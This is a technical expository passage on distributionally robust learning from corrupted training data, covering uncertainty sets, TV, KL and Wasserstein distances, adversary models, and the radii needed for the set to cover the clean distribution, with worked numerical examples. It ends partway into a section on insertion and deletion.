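# Distributionally robust learning from corrupted training data: uncertainty sets that cover the clean distribution

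## Poisoned training data and training against the worst case

Distributionally robust learning is a way to train a statistical model when the training data may not reflect the right probability distribution. The learner chooses a set of distributions that are plausible given the data, then picks the model with the lowest worst-case average error over that set. The method can be used against data poisoning, in which someone plants false examples in the training data or alters true ones. The learner doesn't know which training examples are genuine, but wants a guarantee about the model's error on the clean distribution, which generates uncorrupted data and on which the model will be judged.

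### What training does with poisoned data

A model is a rule with adjustable parameters, written $\theta$, that makes a prediction for each data point $z$. In classification $z$ is an input together with its correct label. A loss function $\ell(\theta,z)$ puts a number on how bad the prediction is: 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, say, or the squared difference between a predicted price and the true one. The learner wants a small expected loss $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,z)]$, the average over fresh points from the clean distribution $P$. Nobody can compute this number, because nobody has $P$. What the learner can compute from $n$ training points $z_1,\dots,z_n$ is the training loss,

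$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,z_i).$$

Empirical risk minimization, the default method of machine learning, chooses $\theta$ to make the training loss small, whether the model is a straight line or a neural network. It replaces $P$ with the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, which puts weight $1/n$ on each training point, including the poisoned ones.

The sample mean is a simple case of empirical risk minimization, since it is the number with the smallest average squared distance to the data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that a single outlier can shift it by any amount. Among a thousand measurements near zero, one planted value of a million raises the mean to about a thousand. Bounded losses limit the damage but don't remove it. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the poisoner controls 5 percent of the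 points, the poisoner can change the training loss of any given model by up to 0.05 and can partly influence which models look better than they are.

The whole process is a chain. The clean distribution generates $n$ points. The distribution that puts weight $1/n$ on each of them is the clean empirical distribution $P_n$, which the learner never sees. An adversary corrupts at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the corruption rate, and the learner trains on what arrives:

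$$P \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{sampling}\ }\; P_n \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{corruption}\ }\; \hat P_n \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{training}\ }\; \theta .$$

### Why a low training loss misleads

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) distinguishes three reasons a trained model can perform badly once deployed: the training sample was finite, someone corrupted the training data, or the data distribution changed between training and deployment.

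The finite sample is the mildest of these problems. Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) note in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* that, for a fixed model and uncorrupted data, the gap between training loss and expected loss is on the order of the loss's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap is about 0.005 for ten thousand points and 0.0005 for a million.

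Collecting more data does not remove the effect of corruption, since 5 percent of a million points is still fifty thousand points. Diakonikolas and Kane give a short argument that no estimator can avoid the resulting error. Suppose two normal distributions have the same spread and means a distance of order $\alpha$ apart. An adversary can replace a share $\alpha$ of each distribution with noise, chosen differently for each, so that the two resulting mixtures are identical. Even with unlimited data, the learner could identify the mixture but not which of the two means is the true one. Any estimate must then be wrong by an amount of order $\alpha$ in at least one of the two cases.

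Distribution shift is a different problem from corruption. It arises, for example, when a hospital trains a model on last year's patients and uses it on this year's. Li and colleagues also distinguish the two by timing, since corruption happens before the learner chooses a model and shift happens afterwards. In the poisoning problem, the model is by definition judged on the clean distribution, so there is no shift to account for, only the finite sample and the corruption.

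Bennouna and Van Parys consider noise instead of shift. By noise they mean small errors in possibly every data point, such as those from an instrument of limited precision. A noisy point still carries some information about $P$, while a corrupted one may carry none.

### Training against the worst distribution

Distributionally robust learning replaces the training loss with a more pessimistic quantity. Around the observed empirical distribution the learner puts an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of candidate distributions (much of the literature calls it an ambiguity set) and solves

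$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

The inner maximum is the model's highest loss under any candidate $Q$. The outer minimum picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Usually $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution whose divergence from $\hat P_n$ is at most some fixed value, called the radius.

Suppose inputs come in three types and the learner has two models to choose from.

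| Input type | Share in the data | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The training loss is 0.14 for model A and 0.16 for model B, so empirical risk minimization picks A. Suppose the adversary has corrupted up to a tenth of the data, and there is so much data that sampling error is negligible. The clean distribution may then differ from the observed one by moving up to 0.1 of the probability anywhere. For both models, the worst case is that 0.1 of the probability observed at type a really belongs at type c. This raises the loss of A to 0.24 and that of B to 0.18, so the min-max learner picks B.

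The figure of 0.18 is a certificate, an upper bound on the expected loss under the clean distribution that holds with a stated probability. (It bounds an average, not the loss on any single prediction.) The certificate rests on coverage, the property that $\mathcal{U}$ contains $P$ with a stated probability, say $1-\delta$. The proof takes two lines:

1. If $P\in\mathcal{U}$, then $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,z)]\le\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,z)]$ for every $\theta$, because $P$ is one of the distributions over which the maximum runs.
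2. The set $\mathcal{U}$ depends on the data and not on $\theta$, so the single event $P\in\mathcal{U}$, of probability at least $1-\delta$, gives the inequality for all $\theta$ at once, including the one that training selects.

The second line matters most because, without it, the guarantee could fail separately for each model. Suppose there are a thousand candidate models, and each independently has a 1 percent chance that its training loss understates its expected loss by more than some margin. The chance that at least one model looks too good is then $1-0.99^{1000}$, above 99.99 percent, and empirical risk minimization favors such models. Statistical learning theory usually deals with this by limiting how rich the model class may be, but Bennouna and Van Parys note that the resulting bounds can be impractical in high dimensions. With coverage, the guarantee can fail only if the set does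 not contain $P$. The inequality is the same whether the model class is a handful of rules or a neural network large enough to memorize the training set. The difficulty is instead in using the data to build a set that contains $P$.

The set of all distributions always contains $P$, but its certificate is the largest possible loss, which is valid but useless. Shrinking a set without losing coverage can lower the certificate and never raises it for any model, so most of the theory is about how small the set can be. Some guarantees don't need coverage. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, cite results for sets that miss $P$ and still give valid bounds on the loss, but such results typically bring back conditions on the complexity of the loss functions.

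*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the method to both optimization and statistics. In optimization, Herbert Scarf in 1958 chose a newsvendor's stock against the worst demand distribution with a known mean and variance, and Soyster in 1973 proposed guarding decisions against the worst value of an unknown parameter within a set. Sets defined by mean and variance include very different distributions, some implausible given the data, and in the 2010s Ben-Tal and others turned to neighborhoods of the empirical distribution. In statistics, Peter Huber in 1964 modeled data in which a share of the observations comes from an arbitrary source, and he later coined the term "distributional robustness". Researchers in the two traditions still disagree on whether to emphasize or discard high-loss points when training data may be poisoned.

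### Three distances between distributions

Three measures of distance are commonly used to define a neighborhood. Let $Q$ give probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and let $Q'$ give them probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. These are the shares from the example above, before and after the worst-case move.

Total variation distance (TV) is the smallest share of probability mass that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Equivalently, it is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For discrete distributions,

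$$\mathrm{TV}(Q,Q')=\tfrac12\sum_i|q_i-q'_i|=\tfrac12(0.1+0+0.1)=0.1 .$$

Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is the average log ratio of the two distributions, with the average taken under the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q')=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{q'_i}=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}+0+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.042 .$$

The sum in the other direction is about 0.049, so KL is not symmetric. KL is infinite whenever the first distribution has mass where the second has none.

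Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which mass must be carried to turn one distribution into the other. Formally,

$$W(Q,Q')=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\,\|z-z'\| ,$$

where $\gamma$ runs over all joint distributions whose marginals are $Q$ and $Q'$. Each $\gamma$ is a transport plan that lists how much mass goes from where to where. In the example a cheapest plan carries 0.1 of the mass from 0 to 2, at a cost of $0.1\times 2=0.2$.

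On this pair the three measures look interchangeable, but two more pairs show how far apart they can be.

| First distribution | Second distribution | TV | KL, first to second | KL, second to first | Wasserstein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 on 0, 1, 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 on 0, 1, 2 | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.2 |
| all mass at 0 | all mass at 0.01 | 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.01 |
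| 99% at 0, 1% at 1,000 | all mass at 0 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.010 | 10 |

The middle row shows measurement noise, which moves every point slightly, so only the Wasserstein distance is small. In the bottom row, the first distribution is a poisoned data set and the second is the clean distribution behind it. A TV neighborhood of radius 0.01 around the poisoned data contains the clean distribution, but a Wasserstein neighborhood would need a radius of 10. Chan and colleagues limit the KL divergence from the observed distribution to the candidate. A set defined this way excludes the clean distribution at every finite radius, because even one poisoned point where clean data never fall makes the divergence infinite.

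Wasserstein distance also depends on how one defines the distance between two data points. Li and colleagues define it as the distance between the inputs if the labels match, and as infinite if the labels differ. This suits the input shifts they study, but an uncertainty set defined this way around data with flipped labels could not contain the clean distribution.

### What the adversary may do

The weakest adversary in common use can only add points, which is called insertion. The classical form is Huber's contamination model, in which the learner's data come from the mixture $(1-\alpha)P+\alpha N$ and the adversary chooses the noise distribution $N$. For example, an attacker can post as many fake reviews as a shopping site lets through but cannot delete anyone else's.

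Under replacement, the adversary removes clean points and puts others in their place. Suppose an employee can edit a database of a thousand patient records, thirty of which show a rare disease. At a corruption rate of 3 percent, the employee can overwrite all thirty, and no method can then learn from the remaining data what the disease looks like. Insertion at the same rate would leave every genuine case in the data. Replacement is stronger than insertion even when the data contain no rare cases. If the clean distribution is a fair coin and $\alpha=0.1$, an adversary who inserts points can move the probability of heads in the data anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. An adversary who can choose any distribution within TV distance 0.1 of the coin, which is replacement at the level of distributions, can move it anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60.

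Adversaries also differ in what they know. An oblivious adversary corrupts the distribution before the sample is drawn, like someone who puts false pages on the web without knowing which pages a crawler will later collect. An adaptive adversary sees the sample before corrupting it, as the employee with the patient records does. In Diakonikolas and Kane's standard model, which they call strong contamination, an adaptive adversary replaces points in the sample. In Huber's original model, an oblivious adversary inserts points.

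Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, give a small example of how seeing the sample can help an adversary. The clean data are fair coin flips, and the adversary may change half of them. An adaptive adversary turns over the coins showing the less common side, so the learner receives all heads or all tails with equal probability. An oblivious adversary that commits to a single distribution cannot produce this pattern, because independent draws from a coin that can land either way will sometimes disagree. It can produce the pattern exactly if it first tosses a private coin to choose between "always heads" and "always tails".

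That last trick works in general, but it requires more data. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) showed that adaptive adversaries are no stronger than oblivious ones when the corruption is insertion. Blanc and Valiant prove the same for all the usual kinds of corruption. They take a method that works on $n$ points against an oblivious adversary, collect a larger data set of $m$ points, and run the method on $n$ of them picked at random. Against an adaptive adversary this succeeds about as often as the original did, provided that $m$ is of order $n^4(\ln d)^2/\varepsilon^4$, where $d$ is the number of values the adversary could change a point to and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable difference in success rate. For $n=1{,}000$ the factor $n^4$ alone is a trillion. Some increase is unavoidable, since Blanc and Valiant also give a task that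 needs roughly $\sqrt{k}$ samples against an oblivious adversary who deletes points and roughly $k$ against an adaptive one. A learner with a fixed data set therefore still has to decide which adversary to guard against.

An adaptive adversary can replace at most $\alpha n$ of the $n$ sample points. Each point has weight $1/n$, so $\mathrm{TV}(P_n,\hat P_n)\le\alpha$, and a TV neighborhood of radius $\alpha$ around the observed empirical distribution $\hat P_n$ always contains the clean empirical distribution $P_n$. This isn't guaranteed against an oblivious adversary, because the number of corrupted points in the sample is then random. It averages $\alpha n$ if the adversary uses the full allowance, and is often somewhat higher. Against either adversary, the neighborhood may not contain $P$, because the clean points are only a sample from $P$. To cover $P$, the uncertainty set must also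 account for the distance between $P_n$ and $P$.

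## How large the set must be for clean data

If the data are uncorrupted ($\alpha=0$), the observed empirical distribution $\hat P_n$ is the clean one, $P_n$, and coverage can fail only because of sampling error. The radius must therefore be at least the distance between $P_n$ and $P$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Unlike the extra radius that corruption requires, this distance shrinks as $n$ grows, at a rate that depends on the measure of distance and on how many different values a data point can take.

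### A finite number of categories

Suppose every data point falls into one of $k$ categories. TV distance is the largest gap in probability over all events, and with $k$ categories there are only $2^k$ of these, one for each subset. For a single event $A$, the share $P_n(A)$ is an average of $n$ independent zeros and ones with mean $P(A)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, this share exceeds $P(A)$ by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. (A shortfall on $A$ is an excess on its complement, so it is enough to look at excesses.) Adding up over all events gives

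$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{TV}(P_n,P)\ge t\big]\le 2^k e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the radius

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. For $k=10$ and 95 percent confidence the numerator is $6.93+3.00=9.93$, so the radius is about 0.022 at $n=10{,}000$ and 0.0022 at $n=1{,}000{,}000$. This is not far from the best possible. If $P$ is uniform over the ten categories, the TV distance between $P$ and a sample of 10,000 averages about 0.012, and that average also grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

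The dependence on $k$ is harmless with ten categories, but it becomes a problem for realistic records, which can have many more. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible combinations of answers. With a million respondents, the formula gives a radius of 0.60, so more than half of the probability can move in the worst case.

For KL, the proof counts possible empirical distributions instead of events. It is a finite-sample form of Sanov's theorem, by which the probability that the empirical distribution is close to some $Q$ other than $P$ falls roughly like $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$.

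1. Fix a possible empirical distribution $Q$ with shares $q_1,\dots,q_k$. Any sequence of $n$ points with these shares has probability $\prod_i p_i^{nq_i}$ under $P$ and $\prod_i q_i^{nq_i}$ under $Q$. The ratio of the two is exactly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$.
2. All the sequences with these shares together have probability at most 1 under $Q$, so under $P$ they have probability at most $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$.
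3. The count in each category is a whole number between 0 and $n$, so there are at most $(n+1)^k$ possible empirical distributions. Adding up over those whose divergence from $P$ exceeds $r$ gives

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|P)>r\big]\le (n+1)^k e^{-rn}.$$

Confidence $1-\delta$ therefore requires $r=\big(k\ln(n+1)+\ln(1/\delta)\big)/n$, which is of order $k\log n/n$. For ten categories and 95 percent confidence, $r$ is 0.0095 at $n=10{,}000$ and 0.00014 at $n=1{,}000{,}000$. KL radii look small next to TV radii because KL divergence grows with the square of a small shift. Moving a fair coin's probability of heads from 0.5 to $0.5+x$ produces a divergence of about $2x^2$, so a radius of 0.0095 allows a shift of almost 0.07.

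The counting argument gives a larger radius than necessary. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) uses a smaller one from classical statistics, $\chi^2_{k-1}/(2n)$, where $\chi^2_{k-1}$ is the 95th percentile of a sum of $k-1$ squared independent standard normal variables. This radius has no logarithm. For ten categories the percentile is 16.9, so the radius at $n=10{,}000$ is 0.00085, less than a tenth of the earlier figure. However, its coverage is guaranteed to be 95 percent only in the limit as $n$ grows, whereas the counting bound holds at every sample size.

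The order of KL's two arguments also matters. According to *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017), most earlier work on KL sets measured the divergence from the candidate to the data, which excludes every candidate that gives any probability to a category missing from the sample. A category with probability 1 in 10,000 is absent from 37 percent of samples of size 10,000, and whenever it is absent, $P$ lies outside such a set at every radius. In Sanov's theorem the divergence runs from the data to the candidate, so candidates may put probability on unobserved categories. Chan and colleagues point out a drawback of this direction. A set of radius $r$ contains a distribution that moves a share $1-e^{-r}$ of the mass to any single point, so if the loss has no upper limit, the certificate is infinite even for clean data.

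### Fixed confidence and fixed radius

One way to use the bound $(n+1)^k e^{-rn}$ is to fix the confidence level at, say, 95 percent and let the radius shrink as data arrive. For a bounded loss, the certificate then approaches the true expected loss.

The other choice is to hold $r$ fixed and let the failure probability fall roughly like $e^{-rn}$. With $k=10$ and $r=0.01$, the bound on this probability is above 1 at $n=1{,}000$, and so uninformative, but it is about 0.0004 at 10,000 and below $10^{-43}$ at 20,000. However, the set does not shrink as $n$ grows. Van Parys and colleagues show that for small $r$ the worst-case loss exceeds the training loss by an amount proportional to $\sqrt r$ times the standard deviation of the loss. The constant is $\sqrt2$, so with a standard deviation of 0.5 the certificate stays about 0.07 above the training loss, no matter how much data there is. Kuhn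 and colleagues describe work on intermediate choices, where the radius shrinks slowly enough that the failure probability still falls quickly.

Van Parys and colleagues don't treat the set as a confidence region, for which a fixed radius would seem a strange choice. They consider all rules that turn an empirical distribution into a predicted loss for each model, subject to a continuity condition, and they require the probability of predicting too low a loss to fall at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$, whatever $P$ is. They prove that, when there are finitely many possible outcomes, the lowest predictions meeting this requirement are the worst-case losses over the KL set of radius $r$.

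This follows from Sanov's theorem. Suppose that, given the empirical distribution $Q$, a rule predicts less than the expected loss under some $P'$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P')<r$. If $P'$ is the clean distribution, the probability of data close to $Q$ falls like $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P')}$, more slowly than $e^{-rn}$. By continuity, the rule also predicts too low on those data, so it violates the requirement on the failure probability. The prediction at $Q$ must therefore be at least the expected loss under every $P'$ in the KL set. The set is derived from this requirement, so we don't need to assume that training against a worst case is a good idea.

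### Continuous data

None of these radii work when data points are continuous measurements, such as heights or prices. A continuous distribution $P$ gives probability 0 to the set of $n$ training points, while the empirical distribution $P_n$ gives it probability 1. For every $n$, the TV distance between them is therefore 1, its largest possible value, and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions. A TV set that covers $P$ must have radius 1, at which it contains every distribution, and a KL set cannot cover $P$ at any finite radius.

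Computers store measurements with finitely many digits, so all data are formally discrete, but this doesn't make the method work. Ten measurements with three digits each give $10^{30}$ categories, far more than the number of points in any dataset.

To repair the set while keeping KL, one can smooth it by also admitting distributions close to its members, or center it on an estimated density instead of the raw points. Lam notes that estimating the density has its own statistical difficulties, such as choosing how much to smooth the estimate.

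Wasserstein distance avoids the problem altogether, because it depends only on how far mass has to travel. Kuhn and colleagues present a theorem of Fournier and Guillin for data with $d$ coordinates. For $d>2$ and a large enough sample, a Wasserstein set covers $P$ with probability $1-\delta$ if its radius is at least

$$\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and on how quickly the tails of $P$ thin out, so the learner must assume something about the tails. Without such an assumption, $P$ could have a mass too small to appear in the sample but so far away that the Wasserstein distance is arbitrarily large.

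The exponent $1/d$ is the main difficulty. Halving the radius takes $2^d$ times the data, which in 10 dimensions is a factor of 1,024. A sharper proof wouldn't help much, as a calculation with volumes shows. Let $P$ be uniform on the $d$-dimensional unit cube, and measure the distance between two points by their largest coordinate difference. The region within distance $s$ of a data point has volume at most $(2s)^d$, so $n$ data points have at most $n(2s)^d$ of the mass of $P$ within distance $s$ of them. If this is one half, the other half of the mass must travel at least $s$ to reach any data point, so

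$$W(P_n,P)\ \ge\ \frac s2\ =\ \frac14\left(\frac1{2n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

In a 10-dimensional cube where no two points are more than 1 apart, this lower limit is 0.093 at $n=10{,}000$ and 0.059 at $n=1{,}000{,}000$. A hundredfold increase in data reduces it by only about 37%.

If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the worst case over a Wasserstein set of radius $r$ adds at most $Lr$ to the training loss. With $L=1$ and a million points in 10 dimensions, the learner may have to accept an addition of 0.059 or more. By comparison, the sampling error is about 0.0005 for any one model whose loss has standard deviation 0.5. Most of the radius covers differences between $P_n$ and $P$ that have little effect on the model's loss.

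### Bounding the loss without covering the distribution

A set built to cover the whole distribution can be larger than a certificate needs, because a certificate is a single number. Lam tested this in a small experiment on the loss of a newsvendor who orders 30 units when demand is random, with a mean of about 20 and $k$ possible values. In each of 1,000 runs, Lam drew 30 demands, computed the lowest and highest expected loss over the KL set of radius $\chi^2_{k-1}/(2n)$, and checked whether the true expected loss lay between them. The target was 95 percent, but the interval contained the true value in 99.6 percent of the runs for $k=5$ and in all of them for $k=10$ and above.

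He then replaced $\chi^2_{k-1}$ with $\chi^2_1$, the 95th percentile of one squared standard normal variable, which is 3.84 for every $k$. The success rate was between 94 and 96 percent. With continuous demand, where the set cannot contain $P$, the rate was 91.9 percent for 20 data points and 94.5 percent for 50.

The success of the smaller radius follows from what the worst-case distribution does to the weights. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on the $i$-th training point, $\bar\ell$ the average and $\sigma^2$ the variance of these losses. The cheapest way to raise the expected loss is to shift weight toward high-loss points in proportion to their excess, so that the weights are approximately

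$$q_i=\frac1n\big(1+c(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\big).$$

This raises the expected loss by $c\sigma^2$ and costs a divergence of about $c^2\sigma^2/2$. A radius of $\rho/(2n)$ pays for $c=\sqrt{\rho/n}/\sigma$, so the worst-case loss is about

$$\bar\ell+\sigma\sqrt{\rho/n}.$$

With $\rho=3.84$ the addition is 1.96 standard errors, as in the textbook 95 percent confidence interval, and the central limit theorem guarantees the bound for large $n$. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove this expansion for a wide family of divergences that includes KL. The expansion also implies that training against such a set favors models whose loss varies little from point to point. Lam points out that one could add the standard deviation to the training loss directly, but the resulting problem can be hard to minimize even when the original is easy.

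The set can bound a model's expected loss without containing $P$ because $P$ differs from $P_n$ in $k-1$ independent directions, and the loss depends on only one of them. The total difference is typically too large for the set, but the part that affects the loss is small enough to fit. The table compares the sets for ten categories, 10,000 data points and a model whose loss is 0 on half the data and 1 on the other half.

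| Uncertainty set | Radius | Added to the training loss | Share of samples in which the set contains $P$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TV, from Hoeffding's inequality | 0.022 | 0.022 | at least 95% |
| KL, from the counting argument | 0.0095 | 0.069 | at least 95% |
| KL, with $\chi^2_9$ | 0.00085 | 0.021 | about 95% |
| KL, with $\chi^2_1$ | 0.00019 | 0.0098 | about 8% |

The guarantee in the last row holds for one model chosen before the data arrive. Without coverage, it doesn't extend to the model that training selects. Lam shows that a bound for all models at once requires a larger $q$ in the radius $q/(2n)$, equal to the 95th percentile of the largest squared standardized error across the model class. The learner can estimate $q$ from the data. For a thousand models with independent errors, $q$ is about 16.4, compared with 3.84 for a single model. If there are $k$ categories and the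 class contains every possible loss function, $q$ rises to $\chi^2_{k-1}$ and the radius equals the one needed for coverage.

With continuous data there is no such ceiling, so the model class has to be restricted. Lam requires the losses to form a Donsker class, meaning that the errors of all the models, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, jointly approach a Gaussian limit. This holds if the parameters lie in a bounded region of fixed dimension and a small change in the parameters changes the loss at most proportionally, with a factor whose square has a finite mean.

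An extreme case shows what can go wrong without this condition. Suppose that for every finite list of points, the class contains a rule that is right on the list and wrong everywhere else. Then for any training data, some rule has loss 0 on every observed point. Lam's set only reweights those points, so the rule's worst-case loss is also 0, while its expected loss under a continuous $P$ is 1. A neural network with bounded weights can meet the formal condition. But the theorem describes a network of fixed size as the data grow without limit, so it gives little assurance about a network large enough to memorize the data at hand.

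Duchi and colleagues need a similar restriction, a closed and bounded set of parameters and a loss that changes at most proportionally with them, but their interval is for the lowest expected loss that any model in the class attains. It keeps the small radius with $\chi^2_1$, and its confidence level is exact in the limit if only one model attains the minimum. The interval doesn't quite certify the trained model, which may do worse than the best one. Duchi and colleagues prove that the trained model approaches the best one as $n$ grows, but they give no guarantee for a given sample size. Finite-sample bounds also exist, and Kuhn and colleagues explain that a common way to prove them is to bound the loss on a grid of models and add up the failure probabilities, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

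Restricting the models also allows smaller Wasserstein sets. A linear model depends on a data point only through one weighted sum of its coordinates, so only the sampling error of a one-dimensional distribution matters. Kuhn and colleagues cite results in which this reduces the radius from order $n^{-1/d}$ to order $n^{-1/2}$.

TV sets gain much less from giving up coverage. The expansion of Duchi and colleagues requires a divergence that grows like the square of a small shift, as KL does, but TV grows in proportion to the shift. For losses between 0 and 1, a TV set of radius $1/n$ adds at most $1/n$ to the training loss, far less than the sampling error. Even for a single model, the TV radius must be of order $1/\sqrt n$, so giving up coverage shrinks it by a factor of about $\sqrt k$ at most.

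## How large the set must be for corrupted data

When an adversary has corrupted part of the data, the radius must account for both the sampling error and the adversary's change. In TV distance, that change is at most $\alpha$, so the radius is the sampling error plus $\alpha$.

### Adding the corruption rate to the radius

TV distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is at most the sum of their distances to any third one. Against an adaptive adversary, the useful third distribution is the clean empirical distribution $P_n$:

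$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P_n)\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(P,P_n)+\mathrm{TV}(P_n,\hat P_n)\ \le\ t+\alpha .$$

Here $t=\sqrt{(k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta))/(2n)}$ is the radius for clean data in $k$ categories. The bound $t$ holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the bound $\alpha$ always holds.

Against an oblivious adversary, the third distribution is the corrupted distribution $P^c$ that generates the data, with $\mathrm{TV}(P,P^c)\le\alpha$:

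$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P_n)\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(P,P^c)+\mathrm{TV}(P^c,\hat P_n)\ \le\ \alpha+t .$$

Hoeffding's inequality applies to samples from any distribution, so the sampling term is the same as for clean data. The number of poisoned points in the sample is random and may exceed $\alpha n$, but the argument does not depend on that number. If poison can fall into categories where clean data never do, $k$ must count those categories too, because the distribution being sampled includes them.

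For ten categories, a corruption rate of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, the radii are as follows.

| Data points | Sampling term | Corruption rate | Radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0022 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A hundredfold increase in data shrinks the sampling term tenfold, but the radius falls only from 0.032 to 0.012 because the corruption term does not shrink. The two terms are equal at about 50,000 points, and adding more data beyond that can at most halve the radius.

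The order of sampling and corruption matters when a set uses different divergences for the two. Bennouna and Van Parys use KL for the sampling error and, when there is no measurement noise, TV for the corruption. Against an oblivious adversary, they first take every $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_n\|Q)\le r$ as a candidate for the corrupted distribution, and then include every distribution within TV distance $\alpha$ of a candidate. Against an adaptive adversary, they reverse the steps, first moving up to $\alpha$ of the observed mass to get candidates for $P_n$ and then allowing a KL divergence of up to $r$ from each. With TV for both steps, either order gives the same ball of radius $\alpha+t$.

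Even at equal radii, an adaptive adversary can do more harm than an oblivious one in some tasks. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) studies tests of whether a high-dimensional normal distribution has mean zero, and finds that adaptive corruption requires polynomially more data than oblivious corruption at the same rate. The gap is much smaller when the task is to decide which of two known distributions generated the data. For that task, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove that an adaptive adversary is no worse, up to a constant factor in the sample size, than an oblivious one with a slightly higher corruption rate.

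### Why more data do not remove the corruption term

Suppose the learner has unlimited data and so knows the corrupted distribution $P^c$ exactly. Let $Q$ be any distribution with $\mathrm{TV}(Q,P^c)\le\alpha$. If $Q$ were the clean distribution, an adversary could turn it into $P^c$ by moving at most $\alpha$ of its mass, and the learner would see the same data. Every distribution in the TV ball of radius $\alpha$ around $P^c$ could therefore be the clean one, so a set guaranteed to contain the clean distribution must contain the whole ball.

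In the earlier example with three input types, the observed shares were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the corruption rate was 0.1. The clean shares could be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 if the adversary removed half of the type c points, or 0.6, 0.4 and 0 if every observed type c point is poison. Model A has an expected loss of 0.24 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, and more data of the same kind cannot show which case is true.

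Bennouna and Van Parys prove that this ball contains exactly the possible clean distributions. They also prove that any upper bound on the loss that holds for all of them must be at least the worst-case loss over the ball. No method of computing certificates can give a smaller valid bound without an assumption about the clean distribution or the adversary.

The corruption term is also unavoidable for finite samples, in the following sense. Chan and colleagues consider all sets that vary continuously with the data and whose probability of missing the clean distribution falls faster than $e^{-rn}$ against every oblivious adversary. Whatever the data turn out to be, each such set must contain the KL-TV set, which is the set that Bennouna and Van Parys build against an oblivious adversary, with a KL step of radius $r$ followed by a TV step of radius $\alpha$. For $r=0$ this is the TV ball of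 radius $\alpha$ around the observed distribution. (On continuous data the KL-TV set itself fails to cover, for the reason that KL sets fail on clean data, but slightly enlarged versions succeed.)

Some uncertainty remains even if the learner knows much about the clean distribution. In an example from Chan and colleagues, the learner knows that the clean data are normal with variance 1, but doesn't know the mean. The true mean is 0, and the adversary replaces 30 percent of the distribution with a normal distribution centered at 5. Even with infinite data, more than one mean is compatible with the observed distribution. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives a general limit for normal data: no algorithm can guarantee a TV error much below $\alpha/2$ if the adversary only inserts points, or much below $\alpha$ if it can also remove as many points as it inserts.

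Lower bounds for particular learning problems have the same two parts as the radius. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) gives a bound that combines a term for the limited information in the sample with a term for contamination. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) does the same for training models with convex losses. Its sampling term is necessary even for clean data, while the other term comes from corruption alone.

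The set's size has a floor because the learner doesn't know how the adversary corrupted the data and so can't correct for it. *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* (2023) studies the case where the learner does know the distribution of the added noise. Its uncertainty set contains every distribution that, once this noise is added, is close to the observed data in total variation distance. As the amount of data grows, the resulting decision converges to the best one for the clean distribution.

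### Insertion and deletion

The uncertainty set can be smaller if the adversary can only insert points. Suppose a learner receives 10,000 points, at most 100 of them poisoned, and a model has loss 1 on 100 of the points and loss 0 on the rest.

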